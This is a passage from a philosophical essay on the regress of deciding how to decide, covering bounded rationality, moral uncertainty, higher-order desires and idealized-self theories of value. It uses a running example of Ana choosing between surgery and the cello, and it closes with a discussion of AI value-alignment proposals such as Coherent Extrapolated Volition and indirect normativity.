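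In this simple version, the firm hires 40 workers at every level, and only how it arrives at that number changes. The regress may not matter to a manager who only wants to know how many people to hire. Mongin is arguing against the idea that optimizing is always rational, and he accepts that his result depends on the assumptions about costs. If the wage didn't affect the costs at every level, the regress could behave quite differently.

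Other methods can escape the regress. For example, a firm could optimize at the first two levels and follow a fixed routine above them, so its answers would settle by design. Mongin uses such routines to answer the complaint that every method of deciding is equally open to the regress, though he admits that the routines may be grossly inefficient. Savage's small worlds have a similar effect, because they limit in advance how much a person tries to optimize.

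### Putting the thinking on the menu

Lipman looks for a set of options that already includes every way of thinking about those options. Suppose, adapting his example, that someone offers Ana either $100 or a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so in one sense she knows everything relevant, but she doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman treats her as unsure which of two states the world is in, even though one of them is logically impossible, and he treats calculation as a way of ruling states out.

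He builds her menu in stages:

- **D₀** contains only the two actions, taking the $100 and taking the bet.
- **D₁** also contains every plan for calculating first and then acting on the result.
- **D₂** also contains plans for investigating those calculations, such as finding out whether her calculator can handle 500 digits.

Each new stage adds uncertainty, because Ana may not know how well its plans would work or what they would require. The next stage contains ways to reduce that uncertainty.

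The higher stages can matter, as an example shows (the numbers are not Lipman's). Suppose Ana thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not. On D₀, both options are worth $100 to her. If she could calculate at no cost, she would expect $150, because she would collect $200 half the time and take the safe $100 otherwise. But she thinks the calculation is equally likely to cost her $20 or $80 in lost time. That averages $50, so on D₁ calculating is worth $100, the same as choosing at once. On D₂, she can pay $5 to find out how long the calculation would take, and do it only if the lost time would cost her $20. Half the time she calculates, which is worth $130, and otherwise she takes the safe $100. That averages $115, or $110 after the fee.

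D_ω, the menu of everything that appears at any finite stage, still leaves out some plans. Suppose Ana's first calculation could produce any whole number, and she plans to follow it with a calculation that first becomes available at the stage with that number. If the result is 7, for example, she uses a calculation from stage 7. The plan never takes more than two steps, but it draws on every finite stage, so it doesn't appear at any of them and is missing from D_ω.

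Lipman therefore continues past all the finite stages using *ordinals*, which run through 1, 2, 3 and so on, then ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω + ω and beyond. He proves that the menu eventually stops growing. A plan can contain only so many different calculations, because it branches only when a calculation gives different results. This limit may be infinite, but it is fixed. Some stage is so far along that, for any collection of earlier stages no larger than this limit, another earlier stage comes after them all. Every calculation in a plan on the menu at that stage was therefore available before some earlier stage, so the plan was already on the menu.

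A *fixed point* of an operation is something that the operation leaves unchanged. Lipman's final menu is a fixed point of adding further ways to think. To guarantee that such a menu exists, he has to limit how many levels a single calculation can draw on, although the limit can be a very large infinite number. With tighter restrictions, including finitely many possible results for each calculation and a limit on the number of steps, D_ω would already be complete.

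The economist modelling Ana, not Ana herself, works through these stages to find the menu that describes her situation. Lipman thinks the only reasonable assumption is then that she chooses whatever looks best to her from that menu. She doesn't need to decide beforehand how to choose from it, because any thinking that would prepare her for the choice is already one of the options. An economist can therefore say without contradiction that people use the way of deciding that seems best to them and that their rationality is limited.

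That was Lipman's main purpose, and he acknowledges the result's limits. The proof shows that a final menu exists but not how to construct it, and the model takes Ana's first impressions of her options as given. He also points out that no plan can remove the uncertainty about that plan itself, so Ana is always somewhat uncertain when she chooses.

The result gives Ana little reason to think she stopped in the right place. If the bet looks best to her because the number contains her birthday, and she takes it, she still fits the model. Lipman explains how a person can choose without first making infinitely many choices, but not what would make her choice good.

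### Judging each decision separately

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) objects that people with limited minds don't face anything like Lipman's transfinite menus. He draws his own solution from a second puzzle, about sensible methods that produce poor choices.

Suppose a traveller books the first hotel he finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and serves breakfast. This rule is sensible, but it makes him reject an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and take a barely adequate one at the top of his price range. The economist Frank Knight accepted in 1921 that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Most people who study limited rationality have preferred Herbert Simon's answer that a choice is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, and by that standard the traveller's booking is rational.

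Thorstad thinks a good method excuses less than this implies. He discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They tend to take longer and feel less sure than they do on a similar puzzle without a tempting wrong answer. This suggests that they watch for errors to some extent, yet they still accept the first answer that comes to mind.

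Accepting a quick answer without checking it may be part of a good policy. If checking takes a minute, one quick answer in a hundred is wrong, and a wrong answer wastes twenty minutes, then checking a hundred answers takes 100 minutes and saves 20. A sensible person won't check them all and will sometimes be wrong. Thorstad wants to be able to say that someone who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong this way was rational not to check but irrational to believe that the ball costs 10 cents.

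So he judges each level directly. A choice or a method is rational if it is the best one available, and whether one is rational doesn't depend on whether the other is. Time and effort spent thinking count only at the level they affect, so the time it takes to compare hotels affects how good a method of comparing them is, but not how good the hotels are.

If Thorstad is right, the first premise is false. Ana's choice of the cello can be rational even if she chose her method badly, or didn't choose one at all. She faces several decisions, such as which career to take and how to think about careers, and each has its own best answer. At very high levels she may have no real options, or the best option may be to do nothing, since deliberating at the twelfth level, for example, would be slow and unreliable.

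This justifies stopping when stopping is the best thing to do, but it doesn't help Ana find out whether it is. She might stop at the right moment and never know it, or stop too soon and feel just as satisfied. Thorstad could reply that a standard for judging decisions doesn't also have to be a procedure for making them. That seems reasonable, but Ana also wanted a procedure.

His view can also be harsh. He imagines a mother who borrows too much because keeping her children fed and the lights on takes all her attention, and who then loses her home. He holds that she divided her attention rationally but took the loan irrationally. To soften this, he argues that judgements about people should give at least as much weight to how they decided as to what they chose.

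The social theorist Jon Elster suggested instead that a person should, at some level, stop thinking and act, by satisficing. Thorstad agrees that people should stop, but doubts that satisficing explains why. A satisficer still needs a standard and an order for considering the options, and she can deliberate about both. Thorstad also points out that acting without further thought may not turn out well enough.

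Lin's own answer is, roughly, that Ana may stop once further thought about how to think is no longer clearly better than taking one of the options she has. This justifies stopping at a particular point without requiring her to prove that she has found the best method. After a summer on the ward, it may be unclear whether another week of reflection would help. Lin's condition then allows her to stop, but on Thorstad's view stopping would be a mistake if the week would in fact have been worth it.

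A special case of the regress arises when an agent decides whether to look for more options. Igor Douven pointed out in 2002 that standard decision theory takes the list of options as given, but someone who picks the best of three careers may have been foolish not to look for a fourth. He tried to extend the theory to cover the decision to look further. Ana could then assess whether to look for a fourth career, but if she must also decide rationally how to search for one, the regress continues.

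### Acting for reasons without deliberating

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder give another argument against the first premise in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012). Deliberating is itself an action, and people often do it for reasons. Ana sits down to compare careers because the decision matters and the application forms are due on Friday. If acting for a reason always required earlier deliberation, she could deliberate for those reasons only if she had first deliberated about whether to deliberate, and so on. So if anyone ever acts for a reason, someone must act for a reason without having deliberated about it.

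The same is true within a single episode of thought. As Ana compares the ward with the orchestra, it occurs to her that night shifts would ruin her practising. She didn't decide to have that thought or to count it against surgery. If she had to choose every such step, she would never complete a single thought.

Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation is a tool people use to improve their existing ability to respond to reasons, much as they might use a shopping list to improve their memory. Someone who drops a bag to catch a falling child has acted for an excellent reason, with no time to consider alternatives. Ryle similarly thought that a person could do something intelligently because of how she did it, whether or not she planned it first.

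This is a good argument against the first premise, because anyone who defends the premise by reasoning also relies on steps she didn't choose. It shows that rational choice has to rest on something other than a chosen method, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular undeliberated step is a good one. The thought about night shifts came to Ana unbidden, and an irrelevant thought could come to her the same way. She may need evidence to tell whether her habits of thought are responding to good reasons.

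### Doubts about the rules

So far the regress has come from the limits on Ana's time and thinking. A similar regress arises for people who have no such limits but don't know which rules are correct.

Suppose Ana is 60 per cent confident that she ought to relieve as much pain as she can, and 40 per cent confident that she ought to develop her greatest gift. Philosophers call the strength of the reasons for an option its *choiceworthiness*. Here are some scores for it, on a scale that both views share:

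| | Surgeon | Cellist |
|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain (60 per cent) | 10 | 6 |
| Develop her gift (40 per cent) | 0 | 10 |

One rule for handling such doubts is to follow the view she thinks most likely, which would make her a surgeon. Another is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Surgery then gets 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the cello gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, so she should play the cello. If she isn't sure which of these rules is right, she seems to need a third-order rule, and she may have doubts about that too.

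Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative Regress*, uses this regress to argue that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it, a view he calls *externalism*. Suppose instead that every rule applied to Ana only if she accepted it, or if some higher rule took account of her doubts about it. A reasonable person has at least a little doubt at every level, so Ana would never be permitted to do anything, even if she could do endless calculations in an instant, which is absurd. Tarsney counts Lin's solution as another form of externalism.

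The same conclusion follows from a simpler argument. Any general theory of what is rational applies to everyone, including people who reject it. This could be false only if people couldn't be wrong about what it is rational for them to do, and then there would be no facts about rationality for their beliefs to get right.

Some philosophers conclude that Ana's moral doubts don't matter. If relieving pain is what really counts, she should be a surgeon, no matter how good her reasons for believing otherwise. Tarsney rejects this, using a case from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski. Ana is equally confident in two theories, and a safe option scores 0 on both. A risky option has two equally likely outcomes, which score 1 and −2 on the first theory and −2 and 1 on the second. The risky option averages −0.5 on either theory, so the safe one looks better.

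Now suppose Ana knows that the first outcome will happen if and only if the first theory is true. The risky option is then certain to score 1. If she ignored her doubts about the theories and did what the true one recommended, she would turn down an option she knew was better.

Tarsney stops the regress one level higher. For him, the rule that applies regardless of belief is the *enkratic principle*, that people should act on their beliefs about what they have most reason to do. In cases of doubt, he provisionally takes this to mean that they should maximize expected choiceworthiness. So Ana should play the cello, because her doubts about pain and talent affect the scores. She should still play it even if she suspects that the right rule is to follow her most likely view.

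He defends stopping there by distinguishing two kinds of belief. The belief that surgery relieves pain, and that this counts in its favour, is about the reasons for surgery. The belief that it would be *rational* to choose surgery is about how to respond to those reasons, and a person can hold it without seeing any further reason for surgery. This offers a justification for stopping, but it may not satisfy Ana, because Tarsney holds that the enkratic principle applies to her even if she rejects it after careful thought.

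### Doubts that shrink

Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that the regress sometimes ends without any such rule. He assumes that at each level Ana takes only finitely many rules seriously and that every rule gives every option a score on a common scale. The rules must also *compromise*, meaning that if the rules one level down give an option different scores, any rule above them must give it a score strictly between the highest and lowest of those scores.

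Suppose each level has two rules. The cautious rule gives a score a quarter of the way from the lowest score at the level below to the highest, and the optimistic rule gives a score three quarters of the way.

| Level | Cautious rule: cellist | Cautious rule: surgeon | Hopeful rule: cellist | Hopeful rule: surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 8 |
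| 4 | 7.75 | 6.5 | 8.25 | 7.5 |

At the first level, the two rules disagree about which career is better. By the third, both favour the cello. At the fourth, the lowest score for the cello is higher than the highest score for surgery, so no compromising rule at any later level can reverse the order. Ana can stop there even if she has no idea which rule is right at any level. If she continued, the scores would approach 8 for the cello and 7 for surgery.

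The gap between the scores doesn't always vanish. If the cello's scores start 4 points apart and the gap shrinks by 1 point, then half a point, then a quarter, and so on, it will never fall below 2. Trammell's more general result therefore continues past every finite level, as Lipman's construction does. Tarsney points out that many serious views still don't meet its conditions. The rule of following the most likely theory isn't a compromise, since it uses one theory's scores unchanged. Some moral theories rank options without scoring them, and some leave options unranked. An agent with unlimited powers of thought might also take infinitely many rules seriously.

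When the conditions do hold, Trammell's result gives Ana a reason to stop that doesn't depend on a rule she might reject, because following her own doubts far enough leaves her with one answer. But it is hard for her to know that the conditions hold. She has to be confident that every rule she will ever take seriously, including those she hasn't thought of yet, compromises between the rules below it.

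Andrew Sepielli suggests another way to live with doubt at every level. He distinguishes doubt that a person feels while acting from doubt she would admit to only if asked. He wouldn't bet his life on his knowledge of guitar strings, but he can play a chord on a guitar without wondering where to put his fingers, whereas on a banjo he has to stop and think. Similarly, Ana could act on a rule without feeling uncertain about it, even if she would concede that it might be wrong when her brother pressed her.

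Sepielli accepts that this solves only a psychological problem. It explains how people with doubts can act without feeling that they are gambling, but the risk of acting on a false rule is the same whether or not they feel it. He still thinks it is less reckless to consider a higher-order rule before acting than to act immediately on a doubtful moral view, and better still to consider another level. Tarsney finds it plausible that people with limited minds can never fully meet the demands of rationality, but he finds this much less plausible for an agent who can think without time or effort.

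Groups can face the problem too. In *The AI-design regress* (2025), Pamela Robinson describes designers who want an AI system to make moral decisions but disagree about which decisions are right. To avoid settling the matter arbitrarily, they look for a fair method of handling the disagreement, but then they disagree about the method. She argues that if the designers used the existing solutions to the regress for individuals, they would stop somewhere too arbitrary or too difficult to put into practice. Ana can stop when she feels sure enough, but the designers may each feel sure of a different method.

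## The regress of checking one's own reflection

Feeling sure may end Ana's deliberation, but she can still wonder whether to trust the part of her that feels sure. If thinking took no time or effort, and she had no doubts about which rules of choice are correct, she could instantly decide how to decide. But some of her wishes would still conflict, and she would need to know which should count when she asks what she values.

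For example, a woman may badly want people to admire her and wish she didn't. If she sides with the wish because she endorses it on reflection, someone can ask why her reflection should count for more than her longing. If she answers by reflecting further, they can ask the same question about that reflection.

### Wishes about wishes

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known account of such conflicts in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He describes an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a *wanton*, who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one he acts on.

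The craving is a first-order desire. A *higher-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, like those Lewis used to define value. Frankfurt thinks someone is a person because she wants some desires, and not others, to move her to act. This suggests that Ana could identify her values by counting only the desires she wants to act on. Her values would then include music but not admiration.

In 1975 Gary Watson asked why the higher wish should have this privilege, since it is only one more desire. Suppose a magazine article about the serenity of modest people gave Ana her wish to be indifferent to admiration, and she wishes that magazines influenced her less. This third-order wish opposes her second-order one, and she could have a fourth-order wish that opposes the third. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Watson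 replied that if this only means refusing to go any higher, it "is arbitrary" (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*).

Frankfurt answered in 1987 with the example of someone checking a sum. Ana could add up a restaurant bill repeatedly, since she might make a mistake each time. But once she has got 84 three times, she may be confident that she would keep getting 84, which gives her a reason to stop. Similarly, Frankfurt thought, a person commits herself wholeheartedly when she believes that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind.

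This is a good reason to stop adding, because the bill has a correct total whatever Ana thinks it is, and three matching answers are evidence of it. But if her commitment is what *makes* music one of her values, matching answers show only that she will probably keep giving the same answer. Even that could be wrong, since she might commit to the convent without reservation at twenty and be unable to remember why at thirty.

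Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later ideas stop the regress, but denies that they give sufficient grounds for personhood. *Identification and Autonomy*, a dissertation on Frankfurt, argues that his notion of identifying with a desire became so broad that it no longer separated a person's own desires from those alien to her.

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham ends the series in a different place. In *What You (Want to)\* Want* (2022), he revises the saying that you can do what you want but can't want what you want. He thinks it is slightly wrong, because addicts sometimes manage to stop wanting a drug, and people who want to like broccoli sometimes succeed. His version is that you can't *want to* want what you want. This has exceptions too, but they become rarer with each "want to" he adds. (The asterisk in the title is a programmer's symbol for repeating something any number of times.)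 He concludes that everyone eventually reaches a want they don't control.

That seems true, but it is about control, and Watson was asking about authority. The want that Ana can't change might be her love of music or her fear of dogs.

### Deciding what makes a self ideal

On a full-information account, Ana doesn't need to keep checking her wishes against further wishes, because the wishes of one ideal self decide the matter. But someone has to say what makes that self ideal. This would be easy if Ana were like a chess program, because a programmer can add memory without changing the program's goal. But nobody would need the improved program to find out what the goal was, since it is already in the code. Ana's wishes, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and on the constitutive reading her values are whatever results from untangling them in the right way. So we can't identify the right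 way by checking that it leaves her values unchanged.

We could try to define it without mentioning Ana's attitudes, for instance as giving her full information. That would correct her mistakes about how to get what she wants, but it wouldn't reconcile her longing for admiration with her wish to be rid of that longing. If the facts she has now don't settle what to want for its own sake, it is hard to see how more facts would.

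We would therefore have to give the ideal self other traits, such as calmness or a liking for simple principles, and defend each one against Enoch's challenge. Physicists have a reason to favour simple theories if the truth about nature is often simple, but on the constitutive reading we can't give the same reason for favouring simple principles.

It is also unclear why an all-knowing version of a creature should have authority over the actual one. When Ana's family had to decide whether to put down their old dog, they asked whether he was in pain and whether he still enjoyed his walks, not what he would want if he knew everything. If an all-knowing version of the dog has no authority over him, we need to explain why an all-knowing version of Ana has authority over her.

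Perhaps the right procedure is the one Ana now trusts, which would fit the idea that her good should depend on something in her. But she may be as divided about procedures as she is about careers, trusting long arguments on Monday and her gut feelings on Friday. Watson's question also applies here, because it isn't clear why her opinions about how to reflect should outrank her love of music.

She could also be wrong about the procedure. Suppose she believes that everyone matters equally, and she trusts a procedure that requires consistency. She then learns that it would make her stop caring especially about her brother. She might sensibly keep that special concern and reject the procedure. If her present trust in the procedure *defined* her values, rejecting it would have to be a mistake. Other people trust procedures that look disastrous from outside, such as never reading anything that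 might unsettle them.

It is circular to reply that those people would choose a better procedure if they were wiser. This reply defines the right procedure for idealizing Ana as the one she would choose if she were idealized, so we would need to know the right procedure before we could find out what she would choose. A club would face the same problem if it tried to elect the best voting system by using the best voting system.

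### Why every check invites another

Ana could start with a procedure she trusts and add checks. Suppose she defines her values as whatever ten copies of her would agree on after a century of discussion. Her brother asks what happens if the discussion goes wrong in year forty. She adds a second panel that must approve every step the copies take. But the second panel's steps need checking too, so she needs a third panel.

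Even if thinking takes no effort, each panel has to wait for approval from the one above it, and there is no top panel. Ana could announce that the third panel needs no approval, but she would have no reason to stop at the third rather than the fourth. Nor could she explain why she chose ten copies rather than a hundred. She can always think of a more careful procedure than the one she proposes.

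The regress needn't trouble her on the evidential reading, because she only needs a procedure more reliable than her present guess. It is vicious on the constitutive reading, where the procedure is supposed to make something her value. If she can never finish saying what the procedure is, her actual thinking has nothing to approximate.

Ana might end the series by accepting a procedure that she would choose again when using it to choose among procedures. This would be another kind of fixed point, but it is too easy to find one. Suppose a hypnotist makes Ana care only about postage stamps. If someone then asks her which procedure should determine her values, she will choose the hypnotist's, because any other might leave her with fewer stamps. The same would be true if he had made her care only about teaspoons. His procedure passes the test, but it has no connection with anything she cared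 about before.

A standard may also pass its own test only because it is hard to remove. For example, five members of a club might want every decision to require a two-thirds majority, while the other four want a simple majority.

- If the club starts with simple majorities, the five win, and the club adopts the two-thirds rule.
- If it starts with the two-thirds rule, going back would take six votes out of nine. Only four members want to, so the rule stays.

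A rule requiring unanimity would be even safer, since it would last as long as a single member liked it. Self-approval still has some value as a test, because people have a reason to give up a standard if it implies that they should follow a different one.

### Five standards

Suppose Ana could rely on any of five standards, both to choose a career and to choose among the standards themselves.

| Standard | What Ana relies on | Standard it leads her to adopt | Career it leads her to choose |
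|---|---|---|---|
| A | Her sister's advice | B | surgeon |
| B | Her own judgement in a quiet hour | B | cellist |
| C | The convent's book of rules | C | nun |
| D | Her first impression | E | surgeon |
| E | The conclusion of a long argument | D | cellist |

If Ana uses a way of deciding to judge how she should decide, she may conclude that she should use that way, or a different one. When she thinks in a quiet hour, that seems the best time to decide, and the first rule in the convent's book is to obey the book. But her sister, who thinks Ana should be a surgeon, also thinks she should make up her own mind. Ana's first impression is that such a large question needs a long argument, but whenever she argues at length, she concludes that she can talk herself into anything and should trust her first impression.

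If she starts with A, she moves to B and stays there. If she starts with B or C, she never moves. If she starts with D or E, she would switch between them forever, so her career depends on when she stops. Starting from D, she becomes a surgeon if she stops after an even number of switches and a cellist if she stops after an odd number.

The Ana who relies on B and the Ana who relies on C have both checked their standards as thoroughly as those standards require. Neither has a reason, by her own standard, to switch to the other's. Two standards approve B and only one approves C, but this favours B only if the number of approvals matters, and none of the five standards includes a rule to count them. D and E recommend each other, but two bad standards could also do that.

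With a finite number of standards, every reflector ends up in a loop, which may be a single standard that leads back to itself. With five standards, each could lead to any of the five, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible patterns. In 2,101 of these, at least one standard leads back to itself. In 1,296, every reflector eventually settles on a standard of this kind. In 625, or one in five, they all settle on the same one. For ten standards the proportion is one in ten. Real standards don't lead to one another at random, so these aren't the odds that real people would agree. But if people did all settle on the same standard, we would want to know why.

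If there are infinitely many standards, Ana might never enter a loop. A panel of ten could recommend a panel of a hundred, which could recommend a panel of a thousand, and so on.

### Programs that revise themselves

Choosing a starting point is a practical problem for people who want to build machines that act on human values, because they have to give the machine some initial standard. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

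Yudkowsky wants to start with a procedure that is good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer, rather than define the ideal one in advance. The machine would then switch to the preferred procedure, as Ana switches from A to B. He accepts that different starting points might lead to the same endpoint or to different ones, each best by its own criterion. He would be content with any of them as long as life there was good. That seems reasonable, but someone still has to judge what counts as good.

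Yudkowsky also considers appointing a Last Judge, whom nobody would check, to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, so a judge might reject a real improvement. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists the recursion among the reasons not to give this goal to the first advanced machine.

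In 2012, the computer scientist Paul Christiano described a related proposal, a form of *indirect normativity*, in which designers give a machine a way to work out what to value instead of a list of values. Roughly, the machine would aim at whatever a particular person would decide on after reflecting in an imaginary world with enormous computing power. That person could begin by improving the conditions for reflection in small steps. In that position, Ana might trust a rested version of herself to design a better-informed one. The first steps would be easy, because she would be fixing obvious problems such as hunger and haste. Later she would have to decide how much weight to give each of her conflicting desires, and different small steps could lead her to different conclusions.

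Another proposal would have a machine learn norms at every level at once: what people value, how to find out what they value, what makes one way of finding out better than another, and so on. People could correct the machine at any level, and it would treat even their instructions for interpreting their corrections as fallible. The proposal calls for a level that also oversees itself, because if a separate supervisor sat above all the levels, someone could always add another above that one.

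Such a machine would still need some fixed way of learning, or nothing would limit what it came to believe. Similarly, a computer can run almost any program on fixed hardware. Ana, too, can question any of her assumptions, but only by using the brain she has. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship without ever putting into port. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that Ana check her standards from outside all of them, since nobody can do that. But two people who revise their standards one at a time can still end up with different ones.

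### If every path led to the same place

Under Mongin's test, a regress is harmless if further checks eventually stop changing the answer. Ana could have passed this test without settling on a single standard. If D had also led her to choose the cello, she could have switched between D and E forever and still known which form to sign.

Some philosophers have hoped for agreement on a much larger scale. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says that the earlier book was wrong about what makes intrinsic desires open to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent.

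William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more doubtful. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they think people in a future society are unlikely to agree widely on what is best and act on it, especially if there are no independent moral facts to discover. They put more hope in bargains between people who still disagree. They are writing about whole societies, but the same doubt applies to the many possible versions of one person. Different versions of Ana could disagree even if they had all studied the same things, because her tastes can depend on the order of her experiences.

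Ana might bet on convergence anyway. If all the good ways of reflecting lead to the same values, she gains by deferring to them. If they don't, no answer is better than any other, so she seems to have nothing to lose. The bet makes sense for someone who has no idea what she values. But if Ana already cares deeply about relieving pain, she has something to lose, because she might defer to a procedure that makes her stop caring about it when an equally good one would have let her continue.

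Even agreement among Ana's possible selves might not be enough. Suppose every careful way of reflecting would eventually lead her to read the novel that turns its readers into egoists. Her possible selves would then all agree, but perhaps only because the novel had made them all egoists.

### Living with several answers

Another reply is that Ana can tolerate some vagueness. People can be bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. Her ideal selves may disagree about surgery and the cello, but probably none of them would want her to spend forty years sorting gravel. If so, doing it would be a mistake by every standard she might come to accept. This applies Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule to ideal selves instead of actual choices.

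Yudkowsky builds a similar caution into his machine, using three measures of how uncertain a person's idealized wishes are:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable they are. Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is how far they contradict themselves. Fred might want a banana only when he hasn't got one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person he is now.

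As these increase, the machine should become much more reluctant to steer people towards an outcome, but only a little more reluctant to warn them away from one. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have.

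Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits her preferences. A helper could still offer her all three at once and see which she takes, or let her choose the toppings and make sure nobody has poisoned the pizza.

This is good advice for a helper, who can leave the remaining choices to the person being helped. Ana is that person, so she still has to pick a topping herself. Her ideal selves would all tell her not to poison anyone, which she already knew.

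### Choosing which ideal self to obey

Alex Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealizing a person produces too many ideal selves to settle what that person should do. One of his examples is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work, and above all wants to protect the environment. If we make her fully informed and consistent, she could become a marine biologist, a conservationist, a banker who invests in green technology, or an eco-terrorist. Each of these selves could endorse her own life, and some would be horrified by the others. Horne suggests that Greenie should simply choose.

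Greenie could follow whichever ideal self is most like her now. Horne objects that similarity can be measured in several ways, such as by how many of her desires survive or how strong those desires are. He also thinks that the closest ideal self has no more authority over her than the others, since all of them are Greenie with her mistakes removed. She could instead let the ideal selves vote, as in the parliament of selves. But she could hardly work out the result, and it might not motivate her, because the selves on the winning side could have voted for opposite reasons.

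Horne prefers to treat the ideal self as a trustee. Greenie should do what her ideal self would recommend, meaning the one she would choose to become if she could see all of them. She doesn't have to choose a familiar one. She might look at the eco-terrorist and realize that this was what she had always been looking for. Once she has chosen, that self decides what is best for her, much as a trustee manages money on someone's behalf.

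Horne leaves the final choice to the actual Greenie, even though we idealized her because she was ignorant and inconsistent. He argues that she can reasonably choose any of the candidates, because none of them is ignorant or inconsistent. He adds that she can't freely switch afterwards, because if she commits to biology, that commitment becomes part of the person we idealize next time, and banking may no longer be among the candidates.

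People do something similar when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who could succeed in it. But Horne accepts that his solution works only if Greenie would make a definite choice. Ana might choose the cellist after a good rehearsal and the surgeon after visiting a sick friend. Horne also assumes that an ideal self is fully informed and consistent. His proposal could help Ana choose from a list of ideal selves, but she would first need to know which selves belong on the list.

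### Making a value by choosing

Horne still has Ana take instructions from an ideal self. A more radical view is that she sometimes has to choose without instructions from anyone. Suppose she believes she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and one morning she wakes up fully informed. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever a fully informed Ana would do. But a fully informed Ana would try to do what she should, which returns her to the first question. She can keep repeating these steps until she simply chooses, and whatever she chooses will be right by her own definition.

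So even an ideal Ana may have to make a choice that doesn't copy anyone else's. If so, the actual Ana may have to as well, whenever her present wishes leave a question open. On this view, she partly *makes* her values by choosing, much as Nozick thought people give their reasons weight in deciding.

Ana can also reject an ideal self. Suppose she learns that every procedure she trusts would turn her into a brilliant surgeon who despised her patients. A full-information account that used those procedures would imply that she already values contempt for patients. Ana might reply that she has learned something alarming about the procedures, and that it is up to her what to do about it. Her reply seems more natural than accepting the account's conclusion, and it is hard to explain if her ideal self's wishes determine what she values.

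One objection is that choosing without a standard sounds like picking between two identical tins of soup. A defender can answer that Ana isn't indifferent. If she plays the cello, she does it for the music, and she would be upset if someone switched her choice. But if her brother asks why music should outweigh her patients, she can only answer that she gave it more weight, which some people will find unsatisfying.

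It is also unclear how much of the choice is hers. She may be making her values, but when she rejects the cruel surgeon, she acts on a dislike of cruelty that she got from her parents, her temperament and the books she happened to read. Graham would say she has come back to a want she doesn't control.

On this view, Ana can still learn from imagining other versions of herself, as long as she treats them as advisors rather than judges. Suppose she had a ghost that could travel anywhere in space and time and replay history with one detail changed. The ghost has endless patience but is no cleverer than she is. It could watch her spend forty years in each career, and find out what happened to the patients she would have treated as a surgeon when she became a cellist instead. If it watched her life in the convent and then advised her not to go, she would have a strong reason to listen.

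Suppose the ghost can copy itself, redesign its own mind and found a civilization of ghosts. It will learn far more, but it will also become harder for Ana to understand. At first she can ask whether it is right about what she values, but after a million years of ghost history she may only be able to ask whether to adopt its values as her own.

If the ghost were her judge, its verdict would be final, so she would need exact rules for what it was allowed to do to itself. She doesn't need those rules if it is only an advisor, because she can choose which advice to trust. She already does this with her sister, whom she trusts completely about the cello and not at all about haircuts. In the same way, she can believe what the ghost tells her about the patients and ignore it when it starts recommending tiny mirrors.
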